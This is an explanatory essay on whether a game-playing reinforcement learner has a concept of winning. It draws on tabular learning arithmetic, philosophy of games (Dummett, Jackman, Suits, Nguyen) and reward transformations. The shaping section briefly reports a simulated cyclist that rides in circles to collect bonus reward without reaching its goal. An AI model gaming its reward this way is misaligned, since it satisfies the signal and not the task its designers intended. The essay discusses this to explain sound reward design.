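# Whether a system rewarded for reaching a winning game state has a concept of winning

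## The question and the terms it uses

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts and receives a number called the reward, and a learning rule adjusts the program so that it collects more reward over time. In board games the reward usually depends only on the result, with a positive number for a win, a negative number for a loss and zero for a draw. Programs trained this way now play chess and Go better than any person, and people naturally say that these programs want to win or know when they are winning. It is less clear whether such a program has any concept of winning. The answer depends partly on what the program has stored and partly on how strict a definition of "concept" one uses.

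### A program that learns noughts and crosses

A program that learns noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) by playing both sides itself is enough to raise the question. A separate piece of software, the trainer, runs the game and sends each side +1 if that side gets three marks in a row, −1 if the opponent does, and 0 for a draw. Jamieson and Upadhyay (2022) built learners of this kind in *A Technique to Create Weaker Abstract Board Game Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, and the numbers below use their settings.

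A *state* is a full description of the game at one moment, including any history that the rules depend on. In noughts and crosses the board is enough, since counting the marks shows whose turn it is. Chess needs more, because the right to castle depends on whether the king has already moved. Nine squares, each empty or holding an X or an O, allow 19,683 patterns, and Jamieson and Upadhyay put the number of legal positions at 5,478. The program keeps a table with one number, initially 0, for every move in every position. Its *policy*, the rule for choosing a move in each state, is to take the move with the highest number and break ties at random. During training it also occasionally moves at random, so that it tries moves it would otherwise skip.

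In one game, X takes the centre and O takes the top middle square. X then takes the top left, which threatens to complete a diagonal. O does not block it and plays top right, so X completes the diagonal at bottom right. The game is now over, which makes this position a *terminal state*. The trainer applies the *win condition*, the test that sorts terminal states into wins, draws and losses for a player. It then sends a reward of +1 for X's last move and −1 for O's. Every earlier move earned 0.

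The learning rule then works back through the game and changes the table:

new number = (1 − α) × old number + α × (reward + γ × best number at that side's next turn)

α is the step size, which sets how much one game can change a number, and γ is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less. With α = 0.4, γ = 0.9 and every old number at 0, the updates are as follows.

| Move | Reward | Best number at that side's next turn | New number |
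|---|---|---|---|
| X, bottom right | +1 | none (game over) | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| X, top left | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.144 |
| X, centre | 0 | 0.144 | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.144 = 0.05184 |
| O, top right | −1 | none (game over) | 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4 |
| O, top middle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The winner's three figures match those in Jamieson and Upadhyay's worked example. O's opening reply stays at 0 even though O lost, because O still had untried moves after it and the rule uses only the value of the best one. When O next reaches the position where it made its mistake, its policy will lead it to avoid the top right square.

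If O made the same blunder in every game, X's three numbers would climb towards 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Those limits are *returns*. A return is the sum of the rewards over a game, here with later rewards discounted, so a guaranteed win two turns away has a return of 0.9 × 0.9. The table serves as the program's *value function*, its estimate of the return it will get from each state. The value of a state is the highest number among the moves available there.

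Jamieson and Upadhyay's learner needed about 8,000 games against an identical learner to meet their test for perfect play. Against an opponent that moved at random, it was still losing some games after 50,000. Chess and Go have too many positions for a program to store a value for each one, so strong programs compute a position's value when they need it. They do this with an evaluation function, which *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, describes as assigning a numeric score to a board position to indicate how good it is. In recent programs, the evaluation function is a neural network. The terms "state", "reward" and "value" keep the same meanings.

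### Where "winning" might be

One could look for winning in three places in this set-up: the win condition in the game's code, which is a short function that checks eight lines of three squares; the reward the trainer sends; and whatever the learner has stored, which here is a table of numbers.

The win condition and the reward can differ. A chess trainer could keep the checkmate rule but reward captured pieces, and the learner might then capture pieces and lose games. The learner also doesn't need to receive the win condition. It needs the position, the legal moves, the reward and a signal that the game has ended. In tic-tac-toe, the function that checks the eight winning lines could run on another machine, or a person watching the board could press a button instead. If the trainer began to send +1 for marks in all four corners, the learning code would not have to change.

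The table has no number for a won board, because a finished game has no next move to score. It has high numbers for moves that led to won boards, but nothing in the table connects them. The entries for completing a diagonal and completing the bottom row are in different rows and were learned separately. Someone reading the table can notice that the top-scoring moves all complete a line, but no entry records it. Jamieson and Upadhyay also describe a different design, in which the table holds an estimated probability of winning for each position and the programmer sets that probability to 1 in advance wherever the learner's side has three in a row. In that version, the programmer has copied the results of the win condition into the learner by hand, still as a list of cases and without a rule about rows.

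The numbers are also ambiguous as estimates of winning. With rewards of +1, 0 and −1, a value of 0 can mean a certain draw or wins and losses that cancel out. The table does not distinguish between these, although the difference matters to a player who needs a win.

### Three claims that sound alike

People who discuss a program like this can be making any of the following claims:

1. The designer has defined winning.
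2. The system's behaviour tends to produce wins.
3. The system has a concept of winning.

The claim about the designer is true as soon as someone has written the function that checks the lines, even before training starts, when every number in the table is 0 and the program plays at random.

Counting games settles the claim about behaviour, although the count depends a good deal on the opponent. Jamieson and Upadhyay ran 10,000 games between a random player and a minimax player, a program that searches every possible continuation and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The minimax player won 99.5% of the games when it moved first. When it moved second, it won about 80% and never lost. Two minimax players drew every game, as perfect players of noughts and crosses always do. So a learner that reaches perfect play after thousands of games with a reward for winning will never beat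 another perfect player. Jamieson and Upadhyay write that their agent "pursues a draw", although the reward they describe for a draw is 0.

The fully trained learner did nearly as well as the minimax players in a tournament. A minimax player applies the win condition each time its search reaches the end of a line of play, but the learner never applies it. One therefore cannot tell from a program's record of wins whether it contains even a test for winning, let alone a concept of winning.

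A concept here is a component of thought that its owner can use to classify, infer and plan, though theories of concepts differ on what more is needed. Even on this thin definition, having a concept of winning is different from winning. A beginner who loses every game can still know what winning is, and few people would credit a machine with the concept for replaying a champion's memorised moves, even though it may win quite often. People easily confuse claims about a system's reward, its behaviour and its concepts, I think because the word "win" appears in all three. The designer uses "win" in the code, the results seem to justify the word, and "it knows what winning is" then sounds like a plain description.

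### Renaming the variable

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the artificial intelligence researcher Drew McDermott (1976) warned his colleagues about such words, which he called "wishful mnemonics". An article in Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, explains these as names for what you would like the program to do, rather than what it actually does. McDermott's examples include "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reprints a passage in which he says that a researcher who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and that the person he is most likely to mislead is himself.

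McDermott's remedy was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the same paper, gives another of his examples, in which a program stores the statement that happiness is a state of mind. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND as G1073 changes this to the statement that happiness is a G1073, which in McDermott's words "looks much more dubious". McDermott ends by granting that most of his colleagues know the pitfalls of a difficult field and do good work in spite of them.

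The noughts-and-crosses learner is a good subject for the test. Jamieson and Upadhyay's pseudocode sets the reward to "winValue" if the result equals "win". Renaming "win" alone would achieve little, because a reader could still infer its meaning from "loss", "draw" and "reward", so *Truly Part of You* proposes replacing all the suggestive names at once with random symbols. After the renaming, a function G0034 takes a string of nine symbols and returns "true" if any of eight triples match. The trainer sends 1 or −1 depending on the output, and the learner looks up numbers and picks the largest.

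What still justifies the old name? For the function, the justification is its match with the rules that people play by. That is a fact about people, and the same function would serve equally well in a game whose players try to avoid three in a row. (The philosopher Michael Dummett argued that the players' aim belongs to the meaning of "winning", so that a bare sorting of positions leaves something out.)

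Swapping the names "winValue" and "lossValue" throughout the code does not change how the program plays, but training with their numbers swapped produces a program that avoids three in a row. The reward numbers determine what training pushes the program towards, whatever they are called, and that role is at least part of what people mean by a goal.

The learner had no variable called "win" to rename. Somebody introduced the word by describing 0.4 as the program's opinion of its chances of winning.

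The test removes a bad reason for believing that the learner has a concept of winning, but it doesn't show that the learner lacks one. If a neuroscientist labeled every cell in a chess player's brain with a meaningless code, the player would still know what winning is. "Until proven innocent" puts the burden of proof on whoever uses the name, who can try to meet it by showing what G0034 is connected to and what the system can do with it.

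The same care is needed with larger programs. Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, applies McDermott's warning to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. She quotes its lead researcher, David Silver, as saying of one match that only towards the end "AlphaGo thought it would win". She writes that one could defend this as shorthand, because DeepMind's scientists know that the program has no human-like conceptions of a "game" or of "winning", but that shorthand can still mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. That seems right, but neither Silver's remark nor the claim that AlphaGo lacks these conceptions comes with evidence about what its networks had stored. Without the words "thought" and "win", Silver reported that a number the program computes for each position passed a certain level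 late in the game.

Onlookers read things into game programs as readily as programmers do. Joseph Weizenbaum, who later built the chatbot ELIZA, wrote about a program for gomoku, a relative of noughts and crosses in which five in a row wins. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) recounts that he called the algorithm simple and was interested mainly in its power to "create and maintain a wonderful illusion of spontaneity". He thought that an observer who comes to understand the workings often feels "fooled a little". That feeling is also a poor guide to whether a program has a concept, because people might feel the same about any mechanism they had followed step by step, including one that did amount to a concept.

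### What would count as evidence

A high win rate is weak evidence for a concept of winning, because a lookup table can play noughts and crosses perfectly. Useful evidence has to distinguish a system that has the concept from one that merely reaches winning positions. Some of this evidence is argument about what counts as winning and what having a concept requires. Some is mathematical, since theorems can establish how far a reward function, the rule that assigns rewards to states or moves, determines what a system will do. Studies of children are relevant because children acquire the concept as they develop, so psychologists can see which abilities appear together and which appear late. In a trained network, researchers can use a probe, a simple model trained to read a given piece of information from the network's internal activity. They can also intervene, changing that activity to see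 whether the play changes as predicted. Interventions provide stronger evidence, since a probe may pick up information that the network never uses. Researchers can also change the rules or the goal and see what carries over. For example, if three in a row now loses, the lookup table will still produce moves that complete a diagonal until further training overwrites its numbers.

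## Whether trying to win is part of what winning means

The win condition in the noughts-and-crosses program sorts every finished board correctly. In Michael Dummett's view, someone who could only sort boards this way would still not know that players try to win.

Dummett made the argument in "Truth" (*Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, 1958–9), which compares true sentences with won games. He imagines a description of a board game that gives the starting position and the permitted moves, then sorts the final positions into classes labelled "win", "lose" and perhaps "draw", from the point of view of the player who moves first. Anyone who speaks English will assume that this player wants to reach the positions labelled "win", but that assumption comes from the ordinary meaning of the word. The description only sorts the final positions into classes, and it would give the same information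 if the labels were the names of colours.

Dummett's example is a variant of chess in which each player aims to be checkmated. The two games look different in play, since a player of the variant exposes the king and tries to leave the opponent with no legal move except one that gives mate. Yet the starting position, the moves and the classes of final positions are the same as in chess. Theorems about which positions a player can force also hold for both games, whatever the players want, although players of each game will care about different theorems. Composers of chess problems, for example, set "selfmates", in which White has to force an unwilling Black to give checkmate. The variant is the *misère version* of chess, which keeps the moves and end positions but swaps wins and losses, much as reversing the sign of a learning program's reward does.

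Dummett was mainly concerned with language. He thought that dividing sentences into two classes and calling one class "true" leaves out the fact that speakers aim to say what is true. One can accept his point about games without accepting this point about truth. He returned to the comparison with games in his 1973 book *Frege: Philosophy of Language*.

Dummett's argument requires someone with the concept of winning to know what the players are trying to do, but not to share their aim. A chess reporter who never plays, or a parent bored by football, can have the whole concept because they have that knowledge. The argument doesn't settle the harder question of whether something that had never had an aim of its own could have it too.

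### Chess and anti-chess

Players of Dummett's variant behave differently from chess players, so anyone who watches a few games can tell which one they are playing. Henry Jackman's *Indeterminacy and Assertion* (2000) considers a harder case, in which only the description of the behaviour changes.

Two people sit at a board and each tries to checkmate the other. The obvious description is that they are playing chess and trying to win. But if "anti-chess" is the game in which a player wins by being checkmated, they can also be described as playing anti-chess and trying to lose. (Some players use the same name for a different game, in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces.) Both descriptions fit every move equally well, because on either one each player is trying to checkmate the other.

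| Game | Players' aim | What an onlooker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: giving checkmate wins | To win | Both try to give checkmate |
| Anti-chess: being checkmated wins | To lose | Both try to give checkmate |
| Anti-chess: being checkmated wins | To win | Both try to be checkmated |
| Chess: giving checkmate wins | To lose | Both try to be checkmated |

Any evidence for the ordinary description turns out to be evidence about what the players want, and on the odd description they also want to give checkmate. If the players say that they want to win, someone who prefers the odd description can reply that they use the words "win" and "lose" with the meanings swapped. The prize money and the sulking afterwards also fit the odd description, on which these people reward losing and enjoy it.

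Jackman traces the puzzle to the assumption that we can explain winning before we explain competing. A player is competing if and only if she is trying to win. We can use this to explain competing, by first saying what winning is, or to explain winning, as whatever competitors try to do. If winning can be explained first, then trying to lose is as respectable an aim as trying to win. A whole community might have that aim, and the pair at the board might start to wonder which aim they have themselves. Jackman thinks that once we separate winning from what people try to do, nothing distinguishes it from losing, so the two descriptions of the pair are not two different possibilities. He concludes that we never understood winning apart from competing.

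Jackman developed the case as a model for another case, about language. The philosopher Gerald Massey had argued that we could translate everything a community says into its opposite, as long as we also took the speakers to be denying things rather than asserting them. A speaker who seems to assert that all rabbits are vegetarians would then be denying that some rabbits are non-vegetarians. Jackman answers that we can recognise asserting from people's behaviour, and that we understand truth through asserting, as we understand winning through competing.

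A critic could object that a lack of evidence separating these descriptions doesn't show that there is no difference between them. Perhaps each player really has one aim or the other, even if nobody can find out which. But the critic would then have to explain how somebody can aim to lose while planning for checkmate, being delighted by it and being willing to make sacrifices to achieve it. That looks hard, which supports Jackman's view but doesn't prove it.

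Jackman grants that, once people have a practice of playing games, one can state what counts as winning at chess without mentioning that anyone tries to win. The function that checks for three in a row is a statement of this kind. He denies only that such a statement could explain, by itself, why the outcome it describes is the win rather than the loss.

### A general word for what players try to do

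Jackman also argues from the way people learn games. A teacher can tell a pupil to try to checkmate the opponent in chess, score more runs than the other side in baseball, or score fewer points than anyone else in hearts, without ever using the word "winning". Jackman imagines a culture that plays all sorts of games but has no such word. Someone could then introduce it as a name for whatever players try to do in each game.

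The new word would be useful. "I think the Pirates will win" is shorter than a sentence about runs, and "Whatever game he plays, he always wins" would otherwise need a list of games. Rule books could also be shorter, since they could state what counts as winning without saying what players should attempt. Jackman suggests that this convenience misleads us. When the rules no longer mention anyone's efforts, it can look as if players prefer certain outcomes because they share a property called "being a win", and as if there could be a practice in which everybody avoided that property.

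The winning outcomes of different games have no other obvious property in common. A high score wins at baseball and a low one at hearts, while checkmate involves no score. A person therefore couldn't learn the general concept of winning by studying what winning positions look like. Someone who has the concept can ask "How do you win?" before knowing anything else about an unfamiliar game, and use the answer to make sense of the other rules.

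The thought experiment about the wordless culture shows that competing can come before the word "winning". But the people in it may have had the concept all along, so it doesn't show that competing can come before the concept.

A pupil in the opposite position has the word "winner" but not the concept of winning. He has learned how the chess pieces move and that the player who gives checkmate is called "the winner", but he sees no reason to want to be the winner. Jackman points out that such a pupil might try to win, try to lose, prolong the game or clear as many pieces as he can off the board, and all of his moves would be legal. Jackman says that telling him each player should try to be the winner would at best clarify what a winner is, which he hadn't understood, and wouldn't add a rule of chess. Similarly, if we met a society in which everyone tried to achieve what they called "losing",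 we would have reason to translate their word as "winning".

### Whether there is a rule that players must try

John Searle held in *Speech Acts* (1969) that in competitive games "each side is committed to trying to win". He thought this was a rule of competitive games in general rather than of any particular one. As evidence, he said that we have the same attitude to a team that throws a game as to a team that cheats. He thought that both teams break rules, though of quite different sorts.

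Jackman, who quotes the passage, replies that one can describe the offence without a rule about winning, since someone who throws a chess game has broken the rule that you should try to checkmate your opponent. He also objects that if trying to win were an independent rule, some games could lack it and still have winners. These games would be non-competitive from the start, unlike competitive games that people happen to play in a relaxed way, and "winner" would again be an empty label in them.

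*Playing Games, Following Rules, and Linguistic Activity* sets out David Lewis's (1979) distinction between the rules of a game and the directives to its players. Some rules specify how the score changes, where "score" includes whose turn it is, how much time remains and, in the end, who has won. Other rules specify correct play, meaning which moves are permissible and when. These two sets of rules depend on each other and together make the game what it is. The directives "Play correctly!" and "Win!" are separate from both sets. On this account, the directives are essential to playing the game but not to the game itself.

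"Win!" is a strange command, because at least one player in a two-player game will always fail to obey it. *Playing Games, Following Rules, and Linguistic Activity* notes that the losing side at least intended to win, and suggests that a better wording might be "Prefer winning to drawing, and drawing to losing!" Both players can obey that, even the loser. But this directive is close to a description of what players want.

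Applying McDermott's renaming test to the rules shows that Lewis and Jackman disagree less than they seem to. If a rule book calls checkmate "G0034", the pupil learns something from the instruction "Try to get G0034!" that he couldn't have worked out from the other rules. If the book uses the ordinary word "win", the instruction is redundant for anyone who knows the word. A programmer has to supply the equivalent of this instruction, because writing the test for a win doesn't make the program pursue wins. Someone reading the rules of a new board game aloud to friends can leave it out, because they already know what winning is.

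### Throwing a game and letting a child win

At the 2012 London Olympics, two badminton pairs, one from China and one from South Korea, tried to lose the same group match because a loss would give them a more convenient place in the knockout draw. They hit serves into the net. A badminton match can't end in a tie, so one pair had to win, and the South Koreans did. The Badminton World Federation disqualified both pairs, and two more from another match that evening, for not using their best efforts to win.

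The punishment fits Searle's view that the players had broken a rule. But that rule is in the federation's code of conduct for players, and the laws of badminton, which cover things like the court, service and scoring, define the game without it. That fits Lewis's separation better. The South Koreans also met the win condition while trying not to, and the scoreboard showed a win, so winning can't simply be defined to require trying to win.

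Jackman doesn't need that definition. He holds that trying to lose makes sense only against a general practice of trying to win, which allows any number of exceptions. He predicted that a game of chess in which both players openly tried to lose would be almost unrecognisable and nearly always end in a draw. The booing suggests that the spectators had trouble recognising the match as badminton, though badminton can't end in a draw.

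Most people who throw games do it less openly. Jackman gives the example of a strong chess player who loses on purpose to avoid the embarrassment of beating his boss. He has to pretend he is trying to win, or the boss will be even more upset. Jackman also describes track meets where runners heard that officials would drug-test whoever came second. Once it was clear who would win, many of the others tried not to finish second while pretending to compete for the place. Losing in this way requires a full grasp of winning, because the chess player has to work out which moves would win so that he can avoid them, and he has to know what an honest attempt looks like. Deliberate losing can therefore be better evidence than winning that somebody has the concept.

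(There is one practice of universal losing that Jackman accepts as perhaps possible. Every player in it tries to lose, and each mistakenly believes that the others are trying to win.)

Letting a child win is a harder case for Searle. A father who leaves a line open for his four-year-old at noughts and crosses has broken the supposed rule as plainly as a footballer who takes a bribe, yet hardly anyone would compare him to a cheat. Searle could say that players may waive the commitment in a friendly game. But the child hasn't waived anything, and may well object, as children do, on finding out that the father wasn't trying. The case is straightforward in Lewis's terms, because the father plays correctly while disregarding "Win!", and the child's win goes into the score like any other.

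The father wants his daughter to enjoy winning, and her enjoyment depends on believing that he was trying to stop her. She clearly completed the line first, but people hesitate to say that she beat him, since that seems to require that he resisted.

Searle was right that players normally owe each other an effort, but the father's case suggests that people readily understand exceptions to this expectation. Meeting the expectation is also not what makes a result a win. Dummett and Jackman are still right that people generally play to win, and that anyone who has the concept of winning knows this, including the father and the chess player who loses to his boss.

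### A win that is only a set of plays

Some branches of logic use games in which it is clear who has won but not why a player would want to win. Wilfrid Hodges explains them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*. Two players, ∀ and ∃, build up a sequence by choosing items from a set, and a complete sequence is called a "play". Formally, the game is a list of four things, (Ω, τ, W∀, W∃). Ω is the set that the players choose from, and τ determines whose turn it is. W∀ and W∃ are collections of plays with no play in common, though they can also include unfinished sequences for games in which someone has already won. "∃ wins" means only that the play belongs to W∃.

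For example, in the game for the sentence "For every whole number there is a larger one", ∀ picks a number, ∃ then picks another, and the play is in W∃ if hers is larger. Adding one to his number always works, so it is a winning strategy for her. The logician Jaakko Hintikka described how to build such a game for any sentence of first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements with "every", "some", "and", "or" and "not". For "not", the two players swap roles. One can prove that ∃ has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true.

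The proof makes no reference to what ∃ wants. Neither does a result that goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1913, which says that if a game of this kind always ends within a fixed number of moves, and both players can see everything that has happened, one of them has a winning strategy. Hodges observes that such definitions leave out probably the most important feature of games, that people play them. Logicians like to use games because thinking of ∃ as trying to win makes an abstract definition easier to grasp. Hodges says that if her motive is to explain anything, we need to understand what she achieves by winning. We should be able to tell a realistic story in which somebody is trying to do something intelligible, and doing it is the same as winning the game. He calls the question of what she achieves the "Dawkins question", because the biologist Richard Dawkins had raised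 a similar one about game models of evolution, which needed a suitable actor for their "metaphors of purpose".

Hintikka's answer was that the games are about seeking and finding. I play ∃, looking for an object, and ∀ is a hostile Nature that I can never rely on to present it. Hodges finds this unconvincing, because Nature's motives are irrelevant and nothing in the game corresponds to seeking. When ∃ answers 7 with 8, for example, she hasn't looked for anything. He suggests that it may be more helpful to think of a winning strategy as a kind of proof that the sentence is true. That explains why we would be interested in strategies, but not why ∃ would want to win a particular play. It might be more natural to treat her as someone who has asserted the sentence and has to defend it against a challenger. She would then achieve something by winning, because she would have met the challenge,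 and her reason for wanting to win would come from the practice of making and defending claims.

If that story works, it explains why a person might try to produce a play in W∃. It doesn't change which plays W∃ contains, and a mathematician could know everything about the set without having heard the story.

### Goals, obstacles and cheats

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits gave an account of what players of everyday games are trying to achieve. He began with a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole or crossing a line before anyone else. He called this the "prelusory" goal, from the Latin word for play. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching it, so a golfer can't carry the ball to the hole and drop it in. The players accept these restrictions because doing so makes the activity possible. Suits summarized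 playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

On this analysis, winning is achieving the goal by means that the rules allow. In noughts and crosses, the goal is to have three of your marks in a row. The quickest method would be to draw all three at once, but the rules allow only one mark per turn, in an empty square. Chess fits this analysis less neatly. Anyone can set up a checkmate by hand in a few seconds, but explaining why the position is checkmate requires saying how the pieces move. So for chess, at least, the goal is independent of the rules that restrict how players may reach it, but not of all the rules.

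Suits also named the people who fall short of playing. A trifler follows the rules without pursuing the goal, like the pupil who makes legal chess moves for reasons of his own. A cheat pursues the goal without following the rules, and a spoilsport does neither.

Someone who keeps to the rules only by luck isn't playing the game. *Playing Games, Following Rules, and Linguistic Activity* illustrates this with an imaginary comedy whose hero knows nothing about the game. A series of happy accidents leads him to do everything a good player would do, and the other characters celebrate him as the winner. The audience laughs because it can see that he isn't playing. The noughts-and-crosses learner is harder to classify. Its wins are not accidental, since training produced them, but it chooses only among the legal moves that the software offers, so it has never had a more efficient, illegal method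 to give up.

Suits argued, controversially, that a cheat cannot win a game, whatever the score. You can't win a game unless you play it, he reasoned, and you can't play it unless you keep to its rules.

One difficulty for this thesis is that people often break rules in games that everyone regards as genuine. *Playing Games, Following Rules, and Linguistic Activity* uses an example from the philosopher Ishani Maitra in which everyone in a baseball game, including the umpire, loses count, and a batter who already has three strikes receives another pitch. The players have broken a rule but are still playing baseball. A defender of Suits can reply that this was an honest mistake and that only deliberate violations matter.

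In a qualifying match against Ireland for the 2010 World Cup, Thierry Henry deliberately handled the ball and passed it to his teammate William Gallas, whose goal gave France the victory. If a player who breaks a rule on purpose has stopped playing, then Henry wasn't playing football at that moment, and France didn't really win. *Playing Games, Following Rules, and Linguistic Activity* ultimately rejects the view that deliberate rule-breaking ends play, although it first counts this consequence in the view's favour, because it gives a tidy account of cheating as pretending to play. Henry knew that the rule against handling applied to him, and he would probably have accepted a punishment without much protest. The paper concludes that playing requires some awareness that the rules are in force, and that a cheat has this awareness even while breaking them.

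The same paper discusses the card game Cheat, in which players try to get rid of their cards and may lie about what they have put down. A player caught lying must pick up all the cards from that round. The author reports from "teenage experiments" that the game quickly breaks down when people deliberately ignore this rule. So players can cope with a lot of dishonesty, as long as they still treat some rules as binding.

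Ordinary usage gives some support to Suits's view that a cheat can't win. People say that a cheat didn't really win, and sporting bodies sometimes agree. After Ben Johnson failed a drug test at the 1988 Olympics, the gold medal for the 100 metres went to Carl Lewis. But France went to the 2010 World Cup despite Thierry Henry's handball against Ireland, and few people would say that the two teams never finished playing. "Win" seems to have one use for the official result and another for the achievement that the result is meant to record. We can leave open whether a cheat can win and still accept the weaker claim that winning involves limits on how one gets there. A child who thinks that drawing three crosses at once is a good way to win at noughts and crosses has misunderstood something, even though she has picked out the right final position.

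### Trying to win for the sake of the struggle

Suits explained why players accept obstacles. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), distinguishes two kinds of motive for pursuing the goal. In "achievement play", people want the win, either for itself or for what it brings, and put up with the struggle to get it. In "striving play", they adopt the goal of winning in order to have the struggle. For example, friends may compete fiercely over a board game for two hours and not care, or even remember, a week later who won.

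Nguyen argues that striving play really happens, and that strivers aren't just people who value winning and won't admit it. Suppose you and your partner are evenly matched at a game you both enjoy, and you come across a strategy guide that would let you win nearly every time. If you played for the sake of winning, you should read it. Many people would leave it unread to avoid spoiling the contest, and then try as hard as they could to win the next game. That combination makes sense if they want to win while they play but play for the sake of the struggle.

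Nguyen argues that such a player truly wants to win for as long as the game lasts, and can drop that aim afterwards. He draws on what he calls "stupid games", in which failing is the fun part but is fun only for people who are trying to succeed. In Twister, the players put their hands and feet on coloured spots until somebody falls over. Falling over on purpose isn't funny, so the players have to really try to stay up, even though they started the game hoping that somebody would fall.

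This weakens the demand that Hodges made of the logicians. Winning has to be something a player can intelligibly try to do, but it needn't achieve anything further, because the player may value the trying itself. So a person can understand winning perfectly well without any lasting desire to win. The friends with the board game wanted to control its imaginary territories only while they were playing.

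### What the human concept contains

The human concept of winning has several components, and people can have some of them without the others. A trifler, for example, follows the rules of a game without trying to win.

1. Sorting outcomes: being able to tell which finished games are wins, losses or draws, and for whom. This is the only component that the win condition in a program supplies.
2. Aim: knowing that a win is what players generally try to bring about. One can know this while trying to lose, or while watching a game one doesn't care about.
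3. Rules: knowing that players have to reach the outcome by permitted means, so that producing the final position in some other way is not, or not straightforwardly, a win.
4. Opponent: knowing that in a competitive game the other side wants the win too and will try to prevent yours. Card games for one player have wins without this component.
5. Generality across games: applying one concept to games whose winning positions have nothing visible in common, and being able to ask of a new game what counts as winning it.

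## What a reward attached to a game state specifies

A win condition only classifies finished games, so a designer who wants a system to pursue wins adds a reward, usually +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A trainer can make all three rewards negative and still get the same play, so the plus sign is not what makes the system aim for a win.

### Rewards that are all negative

Suppose the trainer subtracts 2 from each end reward, so that a win earns −1, a draw −2 and a loss −3. All other moves still earn 0. Without discounting, the return of a game is its end reward, so every game's return falls by 2. A policy that wins 60% of its games, draws 30% and loses 10% had an average return of 0.5 and now has −1.5. Every other policy's average also falls by 2, so the best policy stays the same. The noughts-and-crosses learner could reach perfect play without ever receiving a positive reward.

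This works only if every game ends. A game that never ended would have a return of 0, which is now better than a win. Noughts and crosses ends after at most nine marks, but a chess program trained on these numbers, without the rules that cut off endless games, would do best to move its pieces back and forth for as long as its opponent allowed.

Discounting causes similar trouble even when every game ends. The table uses a discount of 0.9 per step, where a step is one of the system's own turns.

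| Outcome | Return with +1, 0, −1 | Return with −1, −2, −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Win now | 1 | −1 |
| Win two steps later | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| Draw seven steps later | 0 | −0.96 |
| Loss 11 steps later | −0.31 | −0.94 |

With the usual rewards, the best policy wins as early as it can and delays its losses, but with the lowered rewards it delays both. This does little harm in noughts and crosses. X can win on its third turn at the earliest and has at most five turns, so it can delay a win by at most two, and a loss two turns away is still worth −2.43, less than a win. But in a longer game, a loss 11 steps away is worth more than an immediate win.

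Discounting shrinks every return towards 0, which makes a positive return worse and a negative one better. So the plus sign affects how the system treats delay. A designer who wants to lower the rewards safely can instead subtract 0.2 at every step, including an endless run of steps after the game is over. This lowers the return of every game by 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 2, however long the game lasts. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that adding the same constant to every reward in this way never changes the best policy. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change it either.

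### Reversing the sign

A designer can also multiply every reward by −1 and have the learning rule minimize the return instead of maximizing it. In the game that X won on the diagonal, the three numbers in X's table would become −0.4, −0.144 and −0.05184, and the program would choose the lowest number available at each turn. It would make the same moves as before, because the policy with the highest return under the old rewards has the lowest return under the new ones. Engineers do this when they describe a problem in terms of costs rather than rewards.

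If the designer makes only one of the two changes, the program learns the misère version. Making both is like redescribing Jackman's chess players as people trying to lose at anti-chess. The analogy is imperfect because nobody can look inside Jackman's players to see which description is right, while anyone can read the program and see whether it picks the highest or lowest number. But they would learn only which convention the programmer preferred.

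In *Language for Description of Worlds*, Dobrev (2020) leaves rewards out of his description of the chess world because he wants to describe how that world works before asking what to do in it. He remarks that the goal can then be to win or to lose. Which of these the training favours depends on both the reward and whether the system is instructed to maximise or minimise it.

### Paying for progress

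A learner that receives no reward until the end of the game learns slowly, so designers often add rewards for progress along the way. This practice, called shaping, can lead the learner to collect rewards without reaching the goal. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives a small example of the problem. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, one step forwards and one step back give a net reward of 1, so a bicycle that repeats this forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

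Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move

extra reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs the system what it gained.

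For noughts and crosses, let Φ be 5 whenever X holds the centre in an unfinished game, and 0 otherwise. X's winning game then goes as follows.

| X's move | End reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Top left | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bottom right, completing the diagonal | +1 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |

The return is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.81 × (−4) = 0.81, the same as without the bonuses. The winning move now earns −4, the lowest reward of the three moves, but it is still the best move at that point because delaying the win by one turn would give a return of −0.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.1.

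The bonuses cancel because each move's bonus subtracts the potential that the previous one added. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that over a whole game this leaves only the potential of the starting position, which is the same for every policy, and the discounted potential of the final position. The final potential must be 0, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses. If finished games kept their 5 for the centre, X would gain 0.729 × 5, or about 3.6, by holding the centre at the end of a three-turn game, and losing with the centre would bring more reward than winning without it.

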